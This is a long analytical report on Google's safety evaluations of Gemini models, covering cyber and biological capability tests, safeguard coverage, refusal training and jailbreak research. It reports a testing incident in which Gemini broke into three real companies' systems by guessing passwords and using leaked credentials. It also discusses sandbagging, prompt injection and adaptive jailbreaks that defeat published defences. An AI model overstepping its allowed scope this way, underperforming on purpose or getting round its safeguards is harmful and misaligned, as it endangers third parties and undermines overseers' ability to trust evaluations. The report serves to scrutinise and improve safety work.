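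In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key skills challenges. It found an unintended shortcut on two of them, but Google's experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. The model was now over the alert threshold and had solved nearly all the challenges, so Google could no longer use them to measure how far it was from the CCL.

Google had prepared 13 harder challenges for this purpose. Each simulates a complete attack in several stages, such as finding a weakness, exploiting it, mapping the network and breaking into a second machine. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that the model was below the CCL.

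That may well be correct, but the zero is weak evidence for it. The CCL is about uplift, and an experienced hacker could use the model for the stages it can complete and do the rest by hand. A model that fails at the last stage also gets the same score as one that fails at the first. Shah and colleagues had recommended scoring tests by milestones where possible, so that testers can see gradual improvement.

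Google could make a better argument from its own threat modelling. It studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the past 15 years, divided each into phases, and asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. If Google published those estimates alongside the stages that Gemini 3 Pro can complete, readers could judge how much money the model would save an attacker.

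Google also tested for harmful manipulation in a study with 610 people in the UK. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them and allowed to use manipulative techniques, while the others read flashcards with common arguments. Google then measured changes in their opinions and their willingness to donate money or sign a petition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were both more effective than the flashcards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often, but Google saw no sign that this made it more effective. Neither model came near the alert threshold.

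In any dangerous-capability test, a model that recognises it is being tested could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and its poor score would then be no evidence of safety. In some transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning referred to being in an artificial environment. Google ran automated checks for sandbagging in every domain and had people read transcripts from the tests on AI research and misalignment, but found no examples.

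Outside testing could settle some of these doubts, but Google publishes only brief summaries of it. Google does not name most of the testers, and it says their findings agreed with its own. Readers therefore depend on Google's account of the tests that are meant to check its conclusions.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. It was the fourth such model Google had released in about eleven months.

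The alert may have stayed on for so long because Google set the threshold cautiously, which would be to its credit, or because the CCL moved. Google assessed the two Gemini 2.5 models against a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, then dropped that figure before Gemini 3 Pro. Its published reports on Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro do not give the test score for either the alert threshold or the CCL, so readers cannot tell from the results which explanation is right.

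### The test that reached real companies

In May 2026, Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a capture-the-flag test, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Irregular, which runs cybersecurity evaluations for several AI developers, had set the model to retrieve information from a fictional company inside a closed environment. But the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular had unintentionally given the model internet access. Gemini got into one system by guessing passwords and into the other two with login details it found in a public repository.

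The public evidence does not link the break-ins to Gemini 3.1 Pro or any other specific model. Google has referred only to "Gemini", and journalists covering the incidents did not identify the version. Sabin places the break-ins among breaches during routine testing before deployment, so the model may have been one Google had not yet released.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that the model had treated the three websites as within the scope of its test and had stopped each time it realised that the company was real. She said Google had made sure the companies knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Irregular told the AI developers about the problem in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, when the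 Wall Street Journal reported them. Google had not thought public disclosure was required, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Adkins's reason was that "the model acted appropriately", according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026), which also says that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the companies.

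Irregular attributes similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to the same issue. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argues that the incidents were therefore more a problem of supplier management than of four labs each losing control of a model. That is a fair reading. Nobody was trying to cause harm, so in the 2025 paper's terms, the incidents were closer to mistakes than to misuse.

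Google's defence doesn't address the risk of misuse. It is reassuring that Gemini stopped when nobody wanted it to do damage, but a criminal would want it to carry on and could try to jailbreak it if it refused. Before it stopped, Gemini had got into three real systems using basic techniques, without a person guiding it. This falls far short of the high-impact attacks that the cyber CCL covers. It is much closer to automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, which had a separate threshold in version 2.0 of Google's framework but have none in version 3.1.

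## Gemini 4 Argon: releasing a model that may have crossed two thresholds

Google could defend releasing earlier Gemini models by pointing to dangerous tasks they failed to do. That argument was not enough for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in autumn 2026, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached the CCLs for both CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It therefore had to argue that its safeguards would keep attackers from using those abilities.

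### Two releases in two weeks

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 but withheld it from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users were selected cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, who could use the model without its usual guardrails.

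Google had built Argon partly for this work. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that the model can find flaws in software, check how serious they are and write fixes. Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. An attacker would value that discovery as much as a defender would, which is the argument for giving defenders access first. But their head start was only 13 days, and a hospital may need longer than that to install a fix.

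On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers through its API and to subscribers on its paid consumer plans. The same day, it published its safety and security report, a model card and a post about the safeguards, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

Google published the evidence when it released the model, a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card came weeks after launch. But outsiders still had no chance to point out mistakes before the release, and the framework does not require Google to give them one.

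### Twelve attacks out of twelve

In Google's cyber tests, Argon completed all 12 simulated attack scenarios, while the previous generation had completed five. In November 2025, Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 3 Pro could not finish any of 13 multi-stage attacks. The two sets of tests differ in size and perhaps in difficulty, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that Google's models went from failing at complete simulated attacks to succeeding at them in less than a year.

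Argon completed all 12 test scenarios, but it could still fail at roughly one in five similar attacks. If the scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, a model that succeeded at 78% of them would complete all 12 about one time in 20 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

The larger problem is that a perfect score doesn't show the upper limit of a model's ability. A model that barely completes the hardest scenario gets the same 12 out of 12 as one that could do something far harder. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google could still use a harder set of tests. Once a model also completes the simulated attacks, those attacks can no longer show that it is below the CCL.

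They do not show that Argon is above the CCL either. The threshold concerns additional expected harm on a severe scale, and a simulation does not measure harm. Real companies may have security staff who notice an intruder and shut down the affected machines. Attackers also need a target worth attacking and a way to profit from it, and Argon may be of little help with either. But before Argon, Google did not have to answer these questions, because a model that cannot complete a simulated attack probably cannot complete a real one against a well-defended target.

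### The biological assessment

Google assessed Argon's CBRN abilities against both the CCL and the lower TCL. It also used fixed-question tests and outside testing, and checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly.

Biology has no equivalent of a simulated network that a model can break into, so testers must infer the danger from smaller tasks. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, ask whether such tests capture a model's potential to help amateurs develop biological weapons. Their question arose from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but it applies equally to Argon, because even an excellent written answer does not show that a novice could follow it in a real laboratory.

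To make an inability case, the developer has to resolve this uncertainty by showing that Argon could not give an amateur dangerous help. In a control case, the developer can leave it unresolved, assume that Argon would give such help, and then try to show that the amateur will not get it.

The same reasoning makes deliberate underperformance somewhat less worrying for Argon than for earlier models. If Argon had hidden some of its biological knowledge, Google would still have treated the CCL as possibly reached. But Google could then underestimate the damage a successful jailbreak would do, which matters a great deal once the safety argument depends on the safeguards.

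### What "cannot rule out" means for the decision

When Google's tests cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, Google has to prepare for the release decision as though the model had reached it, with a safety case and safeguards proportionate to severe harm. Google did much the same for Deep Think in August 2025, though only for CBRN weapons.

Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons. As a precaution, it activated stronger protections, including deployment measures aimed narrowly at certain weapons-related tasks.

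The case for acting before the evidence is conclusive can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the model has reached the CCL, *L* the extra harm it would then cause without safeguards, *e* the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth adding when

p × e × L > C

Suppose the harm would be $10 billion, and safeguards costing $45 million, including the inconvenience to honest users, would prevent 90% of it. The safeguards would be worth adding if the probability of the harm without them were above 0.5%. These figures are not Google's, but they show why a company should not wait to add safeguards until it is confident that a model is dangerous.

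However, "cannot rule out" is consistent with almost any value of *p*. It could fairly describe a model with a 5% chance of having reached the CCL or one with a 90% chance. With the same safeguards, the remaining expected harm would be $50 million in the first case and $900 million in the second. The decision to add safeguards would be the same in both cases, but the decision to release the model might differ. Publishing even a rough range for *p* would therefore be more informative.

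There is also a risk that a company will settle for the phrase and stop investigating. Once it has accepted the burden of the safeguards, it has less reason to find out how dangerous the model is, since confirming that the model had crossed a threshold would bring more scrutiny and no immediate benefit. Google did at least return to the question after releasing Deep Think.

### How to stress-test a safety case

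Shah and colleagues recommend red teaming a control case in four steps: write down the safety case and its assumptions, choose one assumption, try to produce a situation where it is false, and repair the safeguard or the argument if that succeeds.

In the safety case for a model like Argon, Google might argue that an amateur who wants a biological weapon will get no substantial help from the model. That would depend on other claims, such as that the safeguards detect dangerous requests, that a jailbreak reveals little, and that Google closes an attacker's account before the attacker can collect enough small pieces of information. A red team could show that the second claim is false even if the first is true. Google would then need a safeguard that limits what a jailbreak reveals, or evidence that detection and account closures are enough without one.

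When the assumptions are written down first, a team trying to break the model knows what would count as a success, and its failures are more informative. A team told only to break the model may spend weeks collecting jailbreaks that produce rude jokes or mildly harmful advice, which embarrass the company but do not affect the argument about severe harm.

Google DeepMind would make up for the testers' limited time by giving them inside knowledge and looser settings. If skilled testers fail against a monitor that lets more through than the released one, an outsider facing the stricter version will probably fail too.

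This is a sensible way to get more out of a small team, but it works better for some kinds of attack than for others. Knowing the safeguards saves the testers time, and looser settings make each attempt more likely to succeed. Neither gives ten testers the variety of ideas that ten thousand users will have. The fourth step can also mislead if the developer repairs only the weakness that the testers found. The repaired safeguard will then withstand the same attack, and the team will need new attacks to learn whether it became stronger in general.

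### Coverage: does Google catch harmful requests?

Google tested the coverage and robustness of Argon's safeguards. Coverage evaluations tested whether the safeguards catch the harmful requests they are meant to catch, with separate tests for cyber and CBRN misuse. Robustness evaluations tested whether the safeguards still work when people try to get around them.

In Google's internal evaluations, Argon refused dangerous requests such as writing code to exploit a software flaw or making biological weapons, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Its safeguards also blocked more CBRN requests than earlier models' safeguards did. This is the right direction for a more capable model, but the safeguards may have become better at recognising danger, or they may have become more cautious about everything that mentions a pathogen. To tell which, we would also need to know the share of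 innocent requests that the model refuses.

Coverage also depends on the list of requests that testers use. If the safeguards block 990 out of 1,000 harmful requests, their coverage is 99% for requests like those. A dangerous kind of request that nobody thought to include would not lower the score. Biologists can make such gaps less likely by writing requests for every stage of the threat model.

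Cyber requests are harder to sort than biological ones. Few people outside a handful of laboratories need detailed help making a dangerous pathogen more transmissible, so Google can block such requests without hindering many legitimate users. But a hospital engineer and a criminal may both ask Argon to find a flaw in the same program and prove that it is exploitable. Google has to decide which of these requests count as harmful before it can measure coverage, so a high score partly reflects that decision.

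A user can also be the victim of misuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a piece of code, hoping that an AI agent will follow them. Argon followed such instructions in only 0.7% of cases in the tests that Punto Informatico describes. At that rate, an attacker who reached 10,000 agents would succeed about 70 times, so the figure is more reassuring for one user than for a service with millions of users.

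### Robustness: how much does a jailbreak yield?

Google evaluated how well Argon resists jailbreaks and how severe the successful ones are. It ran the robustness tests for cyber misuse and for chemical and biological harm. Severity matters because one jailbreak might extract a single paragraph that is already in a textbook, while another might make the model answer almost anything. A count of successful jailbreaks would treat the two as equal.

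Three layers of protection against jailbreaks operate during a conversation with Argon. They check the request and its context, use signals inside the model to detect harmful requests that look innocent, and monitor the model's reasoning so that they can stop a conversation that becomes dangerous. An attacker has to get past all three layers for each piece of help.

In the most informative published result, outside testers' jailbreaks unlocked fewer than 1% of the biological sub-tasks, which are small pieces of work that stand in for parts of an attack. This is good evidence that the safeguards do more than block obvious requests, because the testers were trying to defeat them. The result also comes close to measuring how much of the dangerous help an attacker can get, which the safety case depends on.

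But a jailbreak that unlocks 1% of the sub-tasks does not necessarily add 1% of the danger. In the earlier invented example, a group had a 10% chance of producing a pathogen, and the expected deaths from its four-step attack were 162. Full help from a model raised the chance of production to 50% and the expected deaths to 810, an increase of 648. Suppose this help consists of 100 sub-tasks and a jailbreak unlocks one of them.

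If every sub-task contributes equally, the chance of production rises only from 10% to 10.4%, and expected deaths rise by about 6. If the group could already do the other 99 sub-tasks and was stuck on this one, the chance rises to 50%, and the jailbreak accounts for the whole increase. For most groups, the true figure is presumably in between. Google could narrow the range by weighting each sub-task by how often it stops real amateurs, which the threat model should help it estimate. A count of unlocked sub-tasks with their weights would be a much better measure of risk than a percentage alone.

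### From test results to acceptable risk

Google concluded that, with the safeguards in place, the risk from Argon was below the threshold. The coverage and robustness results support this conclusion but do not establish it without further assumptions.

One of these is that attackers will not do much better than the testers. Attackers have more time, and they can share what they learn, so one may start where another stopped. If a method has a 0.5% chance of unlocking a sub-task on each independent attempt, testers who try it 10 times have about a 5% chance of seeing it work. An attacker who tries it 500 times has about a 92% chance.

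Google replies that the defence continues after launch. The company monitors how people use the model and acts against abusive accounts, which makes each failed attempt risky for the attacker. If every failure in the same example carried a 5% chance of losing the account, an attacker would succeed before being caught only about 9% of the time, and would need around 11 accounts on average to unlock that one sub-task. Google can also fix a weakness once it notices an attack, whereas a red team usually tests the safeguards as they were on one day.

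This reply is fairly persuasive for biological weapons, because an attacker may need dangerous help many times over a long project, and each time gives Google another chance to notice. It is less persuasive for cyberattacks, where one exploitable flaw can be enough and an attacker may need the model only briefly. The result of fewer than 1% also covers only biology, so it does not directly support the cyber half of the safety case.

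A second assumption is that Google assessed its own model fairly. Google chose the threat models, wrote or commissioned most of the tests, decided what counted as a harmful answer and judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Each choice may be reasonable, and Google knows its model and users better than anyone else. But it also had a commercial reason to release Argon, and small favourable choices at several stages can together change the conclusion substantially.

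Google had independent testers examine Argon for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks, and its report describes their tests in each assessment. Outside testers can find attacks that employees missed, and they are more credible because their jobs do not depend on the launch. Their results are much better evidence than a statement from Google would be on the narrow question of whether skilled people could get biological help from Argon.

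Jailbreak tests cannot settle the whole argument, however. A finding that jailbreaks unlocked fewer than 1% of the sub-tasks does not show that those were the right sub-tasks to test, or that the remaining danger is small enough for society to accept. To check those parts of the argument, outsiders would need to review the safety case itself, including the confidential threat models, and be free to publish their disagreement. Google could allow this without telling attackers anything useful, since reviewers can say whether an argument is sound without repeating its dangerous details.

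Judging by the published results, an amateur with a few jailbreaks would probably get little biological help from Argon. The results give much weaker grounds for confidence that its safeguards would stop a patient group of attackers, or cyberattacks that look like ordinary security work.

### Two weeks later, a stronger model

Google had little time to learn from Argon's release before it introduced a more capable model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October, 15 days after the wider release. Franzen reports that Carbon scored 59 points on an independent index of general ability, against Argon's 50, and that Google described improvements in cybersecurity and in long, complex software projects. Google's teams had seen Carbon run for days.

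Google released Carbon the same way as Argon. Vetted defenders received it first, while Google gathered feedback and adjusted the guardrails. On 10 November, Google made it available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The limited release again lasted exactly 13 days. Two cases are too few to prove much, but the equal intervals could mean that Google planned the length in advance. If it did, the defenders' findings would have had to be quite serious to delay the launch.

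Google cannot simply carry Argon's safety case over to Carbon. Even if the safeguards are equally hard to bypass, jailbreaking a more capable model may give an attacker more dangerous help, and a model that works for days could finish more of an attack before anyone intervenes. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates Argon's card to 13 October, the day of its wider release. On 23 November, almost two weeks after Carbon's general release, the page listed no card for Carbon.

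## Refusal training in Gemini and how well it holds

Google's case for releasing Argon depends on its safeguards, and the one closest to the model is refusal training. Pre-training alone leaves a model with no particular tendency to refuse, since an answer is a likely continuation of a question about bomb-making.

### From examples to preferences

The simplest way to make a model refuse harmful requests is to instruct it to do so in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. Shah and colleagues report that fine-tuning works better. The training set pairs harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals would probably learn to refuse everything.

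Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate these examples. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in the example answers become more probable. After enough examples, the model also refuses requests that resemble those in the examples.

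Imitation gives the model good answers to copy but no bad ones to avoid. Developers therefore add preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a harmless answer, a harmful answer and a label marking the harmless one as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use such pairs to train a separate reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the main model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. For one pair, its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is:

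L(θ) = −log σ( β × [ log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, whose weights are θ, gives answer y to prompt x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
- β is a positive number that sets how much a departure from the frozen copy counts. With a larger β, smaller changes are enough to bring the loss down, so the model stays closer to the copy.
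- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural.

Suppose the prompt asks how to make a bomb, and the frozen copy gives one refusal a probability of 0.1 and one set of instructions a probability of 0.4. (Real answers are long and have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Suppose also that β is 0.5. At the start, the model is identical to its copy, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

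After some training, the probability of the refusal has risen to 0.4 and that of the instructions has fallen to 0.1. The ratios are now 4 and 0.25, and their logarithms, 1.39 and −1.39, differ by 2.77. Multiplying this difference by β gives 1.39, and σ(1.39) is 0.8, so the loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. The update to the weights is also smaller, because it is proportional to one minus σ, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

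The loss would be just as low if the refusal had stayed at 0.1 and the instructions had fallen to 0.025. The probability taken from the instructions would then have gone to answers outside the pair, which could be other refusals or rewordings of the same instructions. A single pair doesn't determine which, so developers need many pairs.

### What Google discloses about Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. The critic is presumably another model that rates answers. The post-training data included human preferences, but Google does not list DPO, so the formula above shows how a model can learn from preferences and may not be the method Google used. Google also leaves out how many examples it used, who wrote them and how much of the data concerned weapons or hacking.

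The safety policies behind this training cover not only severe harm but also hate speech, harassment, sexual content and bad medical advice. In automated tests of these policies, Gemini 3 Pro did better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google says it kept unjustified refusals low. The largest change, 10.4 percentage points, was in the test of text safety. But Google published only the differences between the two models, so readers can't tell how many harmful requests Gemini 3 Pro answers or how many innocent ones it refuses.

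Google names jailbreaks as one of the model's two main risks. It says resistance to them has improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that they are "still an open research problem". The other risk is that the model's behaviour may get worse over a long conversation.

### Refusing too much and too little

Shah and colleagues use the example of a user asking how to build a bomb to show that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, since the model can only avoid harm by withholding the instructions the user wants. Most of the difficulty is in less obvious requests, where a student and an attacker might type the same words. If a developer makes the model more cautious but no better at telling the two apart, it will refuse both more often.

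*PowerBench* (2026), summarising earlier benchmarks, reports that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones. Developers have largely fixed the crudest errors. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their refusal rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, an older set of safe prompts, and from 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and trickier set of harmless prompts.

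*RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models from different companies the same prompts about biological research and found refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.8% of the prompts, which put it near the permissive end. It refused 3.8% of the benign prompts and 17% of the dual-use ones, which concern work that could serve either medicine or weapons. If real legitimate biology questions were like the benign prompts, Gemini would still refuse 38,000 of every million.

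Most of these prompts are ones a model should answer, so a low refusal rate is not necessarily a bad sign. The benchmark's preferred measure is the refusal rate on prompts a model should refuse minus the rate on benign ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.92 out of a possible 1, among the best results.

Other evidence suggests that Gemini refuses too little. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 73 harmless science questions in a beginner's language, and counted the numbers in each answer, such as times, temperatures and volumes. Gemini gave the most detail on 78% of the questions. Claude wrongly blocked three, about storing protein samples and growing bacteria. Richter then added Meta's Muse Spark to the comparison and wrote 11 edge cases that hinted at bad intent but were not plainly harmful.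 He faulted Gemini in eight of the 11, Muse Spark in six, and Claude and ChatGPT in two each. In four longer conversations on dangerous substances, Gemini also gave details that he thought it should have withheld, in one case to a user who had not logged in.

This is a small study by one person, and the measure is crude. Richter counts an answer without numbers as overmoderation, although the model may have just given a short explanation to a beginner. Eleven edge cases, judged by the person who wrote them, also can't establish a ranking. But he did examine whether a model detects that a series of innocent questions is leading toward something harmful, which standard tests often miss.

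Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in persuasion. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, they asked recent models to argue for harmful positions, such as support for radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without a jailbreak. The company had tested the same model for harmful manipulation and found it below the alert threshold, so Google's rules required no extra safeguards. That doesn't explain why two competitors' models refused and Google's did not. On this evidence, Gemini erred in 2026 mostly by being too permissive, more so on persuasion than on biology.

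### Why the effect is shallow

Shah and colleagues describe the effect of post-training as "relatively shallow" compared with that of pre-training. They cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who argue that fine-tuning only puts a thin wrapper around abilities the model already has, and Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that most of the effect of current safety training comes from changes to the first few tokens of the answer.

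The invented DPO example shows how this can happen. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose the model had a 50% chance of producing the opening of the bomb instructions and then an 80% chance of producing the rest, which gives the original 0.4. Training could reach 0.1 by cutting the chance of the opening to 12.5% and leaving the 80% unchanged. The loss would be the same if training had instead reached 0.1 by lowering the probability at every step.

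A model trained this way rarely starts a harmful answer, but if an attacker gets it to start one, little stops it from continuing. The harmful knowledge is still in the weights, so someone who has the weights can also remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning.

Both studies are old for this field. Developers have since introduced methods that may go deeper, such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which trains a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. Google has not published a measurement of how deep Gemini's refusals go.

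### Training against jailbreaks

The basic defence is adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. Developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, train it to behave correctly on those inputs, and repeat. The aim is:

min over θ of E [ max over a in A of L(θ; a(x), y) ]

x is a request and y is the right response, which for a harmful request is a refusal. A is the set of disguises available to an attacker, and a(x) is the request in one of those disguises. L is the loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to respond with y, and E is the average over the requests in the training set. The inner part of the formula finds the disguise that works best against the current model, and the outer part changes the weights θ so that this disguise fails.

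In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum for text. If the search finds a disguise with a loss of 2 but misses one with a loss of 6, training will fix the first but may not fix the worse one.

Google has also used adversarial training to defend Gemini against a related problem, prompt injection. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini with prompt injections. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on the successful attacks, teaching it to carry on with the user's original request. The attacks then succeeded less often, without a significant loss of performance on normal tasks. This is encouraging for adversarial training in general, but an injected instruction conflicts with what the user wants, and the model can use that conflict as a clue. Misuse doesn't offer the same clue, because the user is the attacker.

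Shah and colleagues list three further defences. One is an instruction hierarchy, which teaches the model to prioritise some instructions over others, such as the developer's system prompt over the user's message. It mainly addresses prompt injection. It can also help when a user tells the model to ignore its rules, but not when a harmful request doesn't appear to break any of them.

Latent adversarial training uses the same two-step loop but searches inside the model. As a model processes a text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. The developer looks for a small change to the activations that would make the model comply, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. This is much easier than searching through possible wordings, because activations vary continuously. One change may also represent many differently worded jailbreaks. However, some changes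 may not correspond to any text that a person could type, in which case the model is being trained against attacks that don't exist.

Representation rerouting also works on activations. Researchers find a direction in a frozen model's activations that indicates a jailbreak, then train a second copy of the model so that its activations point away from that direction. This is meant to disrupt the internal process that leads to a harmful answer, whatever wording triggered it. If it worked as intended, it would address the shallowness problem directly, because the defence would not depend on the first few words of the answer.

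### How the defences fare against people who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including representation rerouting (Circuit Breakers). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but those evaluations usually relied on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power.

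They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The success rate was 100% against Circuit Breakers on a standard set of harmful requests. It was 96% against another defence, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, compared with 2% under a fixed test. The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every defence they faced. An automated attack had a success rate of only 69% on a subset of those tasks.

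These figures seriously undermine the original papers, but they overstate how easy it is to misuse a commercial model. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail rather than how hard it was to break. They also tested each defence in isolation, and many of the 12 dealt only with prompt injection. Five months earlier, Google DeepMind had drawn the same lesson from its own experiments with Gemini, in which defences that looked good against fixed attacks became much less effective once the attacks adapted.

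The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests complete commercial systems, including their monitors as well as their refusal training. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, for every system they had examined. The forbidden information they got this way was roughly as accurate as what a similar model with no safeguards would have given them.

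However, jailbreaking a system had come to require much more effort. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked biological misuse in one leading system. In another, released six months later, the same result took a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

Protection was also very uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that jailbreaks took about five hours of work for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Greater capability does not by itself make models more robust. Across the models that AISI compared, scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Developers make models robust by investing in safeguards, which any of them could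 do.

Even a low failure rate gives limited protection against repeated attempts. In a public challenge that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in only 1.47% of their conversations with the most robust model, but they got every model to show every forbidden behaviour. If conversations were independent, someone who tried 100 of them at that rate would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

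Google did poorly in these comparisons before Argon. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack that FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

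Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that this was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are much more severe than others. The objection is fair, and Google's own tests had put Gemini 3.1 Pro below every CCL for misuse, so jailbreaking it should have been of limited use for a severe attack. But the test compared models under identical conditions, and two other companies clearly did better. Outside testers' jailbreaks later unlocked fewer than 1% of biological sub-tasks on Argon, which suggests that Google has improved, although the two tests measured different things.

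### Whether full robustness is possible

Some researchers doubt that training will ever make a model completely robust. Their main evidence comes from image classifiers. Shah and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* and points out that researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on the problem over a decade. Yet someone with full access to a classifier can still easily find images that fool it.

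Text is harder than images in one respect, because nobody knows how to check whether a defence has worked. An attacker can adjust a picture in tiny steps and keep the changes that help, but a prompt is a sequence of separate tokens and can't be adjusted as gradually. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and testers can try only a negligible share of them. If they find no jailbreak, someone else still might. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can never prove a defence robust, only fail to break it.

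Shah and colleagues partly agree. They accept that it might be impossible to train a model to resist every jailbreak, and they mention early evidence that one family of jailbreaks works better on larger models. The history of image classifiers is not conclusive, because a commercial developer can hide its weights, monitor its users and repair the model after an attack, while academic work on images mostly assumes that the developer can't do these things. These measures are a reason to add other safeguards, but they give no reason to expect that refusal training alone will hold, and neither have events since the 2025 paper. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

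### What a higher price buys

Google DeepMind treats refusal as one of several layers of defense, so it doesn't have to be perfect. The company says of prompt injection that "no model is completely immune" and that it aims to make attacks harder and more resource-intensive. The same reasoning applies to misuse. Refusals stop the many people who would give up after asking once, and anyone more persistent has to make repeated attempts, which monitors can detect.

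UK AISI also argues that because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, attackers will eventually be able to get that ability from a model without safeguards. If the leading models are well defended until then, society gains what the institute calls an adaptation buffer, time to patch software, improve medical defences and pass laws. The buffer may be short, since the institute estimated that the best open models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

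Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle if every attacker has to repeat it, but if one expert posts the result online, others can use it with almost no effort. One AISI test took only 10 minutes because the weakness was already public. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore helps only if the developer quickly finds and blocks the published ones. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models at a cost below $14,000. That cost would deter a casual attacker but not a group already spending money on a laboratory.

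## Attempts to remove dangerous capabilities from a model

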